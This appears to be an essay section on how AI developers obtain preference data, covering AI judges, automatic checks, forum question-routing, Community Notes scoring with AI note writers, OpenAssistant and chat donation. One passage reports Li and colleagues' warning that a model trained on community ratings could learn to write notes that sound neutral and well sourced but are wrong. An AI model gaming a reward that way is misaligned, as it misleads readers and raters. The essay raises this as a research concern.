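In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels produced a better model than any human-labelled dataset. Liu and colleagues combined all their AI judges into a single judge, which averaged 86.0 on the same seven tests as their reward models. This was slightly better than the reward model trained on 26 million pairs, but worse than the version with reversed labels. The combined judge beat both reward models on tests of correctness and lost to the better one on tests of human preference.

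The case has probably become stronger since then. Liu and colleagues could not afford to label data at scale with the newest reasoning models, and today's models are much better than those of 2025. Their test without human checks measured only the judges they used, so the nine-point gap may not last.

But the AI labels in these projects still depended partly on human judgement. Skywork's judges saw human-labelled examples, and the small models in the study by Afzali and colleagues learned from 30% of the original labels. Bad human labels can therefore affect many AI labels. When the researchers deliberately added misleading labels that favoured harmful replies, the larger model's success rate on prompts that test harmlessness fell from 69.3% with 5% bad labels to 65.1% with 20%.

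Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 84%

of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 75% of the time, and their agreement gives false reassurance.

Some reward models seem to share errors. Liu and colleagues asked people to check labels that had passed a filter based on two of Skywork's earlier reward models. People agreed with 69% of the labels kept by one model, 72% of those kept by the other and 71% of those kept by the two together. The two models had similar training data. Such overlap is common, as 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had been trained on very similar data. People agreed with 86% of the labels kept by the newer pair of reward models, which had learned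 from the human-checked examples.

AI judges may also favour writing like their own. *HelpSteer3-Preference* cites evidence that GPT-4 prefers its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. This is a risk when GPT-4 both labels the training data, as in UltraFeedback, and tests the resulting model, as in AlpacaEval. A judge from another company may help, but the 21 models in the study by Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the same values even though they came from many developers.

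AI judges need an independent check, but often nobody does one. Liu and colleagues note that AI models or automatic methods made most of the labels in preference benchmarks, so they also tested their reward model on a private set of human judgements. It agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot repeat the test, but it is better evidence of human preferences than another AI judge's approval.

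Whether human raters are needed depends on the question. An AI judge with a search engine may be better than a typical rater at checking a date or a chemical formula. But a judge can only predict what people in Brazil want from a chatbot, and developers need fresh human answers to find out when that prediction has become wrong. Checking a judge takes far fewer human labels than training a reward model from scratch, so developers who use AI judges still need some human labels, but far fewer.

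### Where tests and proofs are enough

A program can check some answers without a human rater or an AI judge. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or check whether a reply stays under 100 words. A proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. Developers can reward a model directly for passing these checks, and padding or flattery won't help it pass.

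Automatic checks cover only what somebody has specified. A program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, or fail on a case the tests left out. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but not that the theorem is the one the mathematician intended, or that the proof helps anyone understand the theorem. HelpSteer3's coding raters considered comments and style because the people who use code have to read it.

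The Skywork collection gives a rough idea of how many comparisons automatic checks could settle. Coding makes up 32.7% of its pairs and mathematics 7.5%, so tests and known solutions could settle about 40% at most, and fewer in practice because many coding questions ask for advice or an explanation. Requests for information are the largest category, at 40.4%. Many of these have correct answers, but a person or an AI judge must find and weigh the evidence. Advice and creative writing make up another 15%, and often have no correct answer to check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and creativity no simple test can measure.

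## Proposals to keep human feedback public

Only people can say what advice or fiction they want from a chatbot, and companies keep most of the judgements they collect private. Open human feedback, meaning public, reusable human judgements of answers, therefore needs new sources as forums decline. Researchers have suggested that AI companies send hard questions to forums, that AI models learn from voting systems that favour answers supported by opposing groups, and that volunteers write and rate answers or donate their own chats.

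### Sending hard questions to a forum

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose a trade between AI companies and forums that involves no money. A company sends a forum questions its model handles badly, and the forum's users answer them in public. The company gets expert answers to train on, and the forum gets new activity.

The company wants questions, however obscure, that expose gaps in its model, while the forum wants questions that many people will read. Both also have information they want to keep private. For example, a full list of a model's failures would interest competitors. In each weekly round, the company therefore picks up to 100 questions from a private pool, and the forum publishes at most 50 of them by its own rules.

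The researchers simulated a year in which a company sends questions to a forum that can reject them, using 396,408 real questions from five Stack Exchange sites. They measured a question's value to the forum by its views and its value to the company by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. The two were almost unrelated (average rank correlation −0.06), so the forum will reject many of the questions if the company sends only those with the highest perplexity.

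A better strategy is for the company to multiply each question's perplexity by the chance that the forum will accept it, estimated from the forum's past decisions. A question with a perplexity of 100 and a 20% chance scores 20, while one with a perplexity of 60 and a 50% chance scores 30, so the company sends the second. The table compares each strategy with an ideal in which both sides share all their information and choose together. The ranges cover three language models.

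| How the company chooses | Company's share of the ideal | Forum's share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Perplexity × chance of acceptance | 51–63% | 59–70% |
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |

These shares are probably too low. The ideal is too hard to compute exactly, so the researchers tried several approximate methods and compared each side with the best result any method found for it.

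A bigger weakness of the simulation is that nobody answered a question sent by an AI company. People had asked all the questions for their own reasons, and a program that predicted views stood in for the forum. Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of what a model would learn. One high-perplexity question is titled "GitHub uploaded file output trouble", which is surprising mainly because it is vague.

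### Would anyone answer honestly, or at all?

Both the company and the forum could cheat. A company that has learned what the forum accepts could reword dull questions to look popular, and the forum can't check whether the model failed on them. Fono and colleagues note that a forum may reject a whole batch of questions that seems to serve only the company. But the forum doesn't know what each question is worth to the company, so it can't tell how one-sided a batch is.

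The model also includes only one company. On Stack Exchange, the answers would carry an open licence, so every competitor could train on them without revealing any weaknesses of its own. Each company would therefore have a reason to let the others ask the questions. The researchers acknowledge that several companies might behave differently from one, but did not simulate this.

Another objection is that volunteers would be working unpaid for some of the world's richest companies. Fono and colleagues reply that paying the forum would make things worse, because volunteers would see others profit from their work and the forum would come to depend on its sponsor. That is a reasonable argument against paying the forum, but it doesn't explain why volunteers would help a company for nothing. Some Stack Overflow users defaced their own answers when the site made its agreement with OpenAI. A trial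 with clearly labelled questions would show how many volunteers object to helping companies without pay.

The company might also take its questions from private chats. If it posts such a question itself, it may expose the user, and the user won't be on the forum to clarify the problem, try the answers or accept one. It would be better to let the user post the question with one click after the chatbot fails to answer it.

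Even if all this worked, it would produce little preference data. Fifty questions a week is 2,600 a year. If they drew answers at Stack Overflow's rate from early 2023, they would guarantee only about 430 preference pairs a year. Those pairs could help test a model on new software, but they are far too few to train a general reward model.

### Votes that reward agreement across camps

Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) launched in 2021, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Contributors write short notes with sources, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the system, which predicts each rating as

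rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, is what remains after accounting for these terms. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

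Suppose 70 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 30 have a viewpoint of −1. They are all equally generous, μ is 0.5, and each rates a note as helpful (1) or not helpful (0).

| | Helpful, camp of 70 | Helpful, camp of 30 | Helpful, everyone | Slant (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 63 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 66% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note B | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60% | 0 | 0.1 |

Note A wins a majority vote. Under the Community Notes formula, A's slant explains all of its support in the larger camp (0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9) and its lack of support in the smaller one (0.5 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.1), so its score, the middle term, is zero and note B wins. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, and a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to overcome this.

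Buying votes is harder on Community Notes than on Reddit. The algorithm tends to treat agreement among accounts that always vote together as a shared viewpoint, so a cheat needs accounts with a history of disagreeing. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), contributors must also have been active on X for six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record.

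But the rule measures agreement, and people can disagree about things that are true. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed it, and both people and AI models wrote notes, but none of the notes got enough support across camps to appear. The notes that do appear may usually be right. One study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate, but that figure doesn't cover the corrections that never appeared.

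Forums could not easily copy the method. It requires records of how each person voted on many posts, and neither Reddit nor Stack Exchange publishes these.

### Training AI models on the ratings

Li and colleagues, some of whom run Community Notes at X, proposed letting AI models write notes while only people rate them. They also proposed training the models on those ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a new note, and the system would combine these predictions into an expected i_n, which would be the reward. In the example above, note A would get a reward of 0 and note B would get 0.1, whereas a reward model trained on everyone's ratings combined would score note A higher.

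Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. It might also converge on one bland style that offends nobody. They suggest countering this by rewarding novelty as well as high scores, and by having AI models argue for and against a note to help raters find its flaws. The paper proposed these ideas for future research and did not test them.

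The nearest thing to a result comes from X itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a note-writing system that uses two versions of X's Grok model. They trained one of them on data about what people had found helpful, though they don't say that they used reinforcement learning. (The name has also spread to unrelated work, such as *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which trains on citations.)

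In June 2026 the system produced 52% of the notes that X showed to everyone and used only 22% of all ratings. But training was only one part of the system, which also used other models to choose which posts to write about and to discard weak drafts. Of about 240,000 drafts, the system submitted about 40,000, and raters approved about 3,600. The system also deleted notes whose first ratings were poor, sometimes after only three, which saved raters' time. Miller and colleagues evaluated only the system as a whole, so nobody outside X knows how much the training helped. Comparing the two Grok versions on the same posts would show this, and the system already submits notes by both on some randomly chosen posts.

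Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an outside system that used prompts and a multi-step writing process. The system published 1,614 notes over three months, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

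X showed 13% of the AI notes to everyone, compared with 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. This suggests that AI models can write notes that people value, but it isn't evidence for training on ratings.

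### Who still takes part, and who benefits

The news site Indicator (2025) counted 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and 8.4% fewer active authors per month. Ratings matter more for training, and the evidence on them is mixed. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ratings and active contributors had both been roughly flat for two years. But Indicator also reports a study by Zhou and Hou in which requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Both may be right, since a three-month drop could easily disappear in a two-year chart.

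The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers, which more than made up for the missing notes. But AI writers cannot replace the missing raters, and 88% of all notes are still waiting for enough ratings (DiResta, 2026, in *Briefing*). That share has been fairly stable for three years, so AI writers have not yet overwhelmed the raters, as Li and colleagues feared they would, but they have not relieved the shortage either.

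DiResta and two co-authors also found that X's own accounts wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September 2026. X created Community Notes so that users rather than the company would decide what needed correcting, but the company now writes most of the corrections. X's team says that people still decide which notes appear, and that its system follows the same submission rules as everyone else's. But unlike outsiders, X doesn't have to pay for Grok or for access to posts.

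X can also do more with the ratings than anyone else can. It publishes them along with the scoring algorithm and its note writer's code, so outsiders can check how a note got its score. But Miller and colleagues mention in a footnote that X forbids others to train a foundation or frontier model on its content, while X has trained Grok on Community Notes data.

### What OpenAssistant's volunteers made

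OpenAssistant, a project hosted by the non-profit LAION, asked volunteers to build a free dataset for training chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers wrote the prompts and nearly all of the assistant's replies. Others then ranked the replies to the same message, which produced preference pairs.

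The volunteers knew what their work was for, which answers much of the objection about unpaid labour. Of the 270 who answered a survey, over 95% were glad they had contributed, although the survey mostly reached people who were still active. The group was far from representative. Men made up 89.1% of it, the median age was 26, and a few enthusiasts did a large share of the work. Spanish was the second most common language, largely because well-known people in Spain's machine-learning community had publicised the project.

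An open website also attracts spam and trolls. Contributors earned points when others rated their work highly and lost them when others marked it as spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the complaints against them. Software couldn't do this job alone, because an automatic toxicity detector would have missed many messages that people removed for other reasons, such as errors. Deleted messages had a higher average toxicity score than the ones that stayed, but both averages were low.

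The project's written replies improved models more than its rankings did. Training a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model to imitate the top-ranked conversations raised its average on a set of language tests from 72.3 to 74.0. Adding RLHF to a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its average only from 68.0 to 68.5, and its coding score fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the reward model was trained only on human replies but then had to score a model's writing. Reward models trained on forum votes have the same problem. The project could have avoided this mismatch by asking volunteers to rank its own models' answers, which the team planned to do.

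OpenAssistant closed in October 2023, less than a year after it began. The founder's explanation, summarised in Willison (2023), *4th November 2023*, was that running the servers and moderation teams took more effort than the project justified. The founder also considered the project a success because other teams had used its data. The final version of the dataset, oasst2, is still free to download through a link from LAION, but it can't show what people want from newer models.

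### Donating chats

Sharing conversations that people are having anyway takes less work. For *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) built a browser extension that records a user's chats with ChatGPT and many open models. Users can rate a whole conversation with a thumbs up or down and, on some sites, rate each reply. The team also converted existing public datasets, including HH-RLHF, WildChat and PRISM, into one format. The pooled collection had more than 2.3 million conversations from over 40 models.

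Privacy is the obvious worry. The extension keeps each chat on the user's computer for 24 hours, so the user can delete it before anyone else sees it. A program on the server then removes names, addresses and phone numbers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues admit that no shared text is certain to be anonymous, and that someone may already have copied a conversation before its owner asks for its removal. The delay does not protect a friend or patient whom the user describes. Donation is safer for questions about cooking or code than for those about health, so the data would always include too few conversations on some of the subjects where good answers matter most.

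Ten testers rated the extension highly, but the team wrote in 2024 that the number of users was "still not large". Among earlier efforts, ShareGPT collected more than 400,000 ChatGPT conversations and published 90,000 of them before its interface shut down, and a similar site called Collective Cognition is also inactive.

Companies with closed models can download the feedback volunteers donate and still keep their own users' ratings private. An open dataset can't prevent this, but the copying takes nothing away from other users of the data. University researchers gain more from a recent public collection than a company with millions of private ratings does.

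Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that chatbot operators could collect many more donated chats, since users would not have to install anything. The largest companies have little reason to offer this, because their competitors would benefit. Organisations that host open models have more to gain because they lack such data, and they could put a "donate this chat" button beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.
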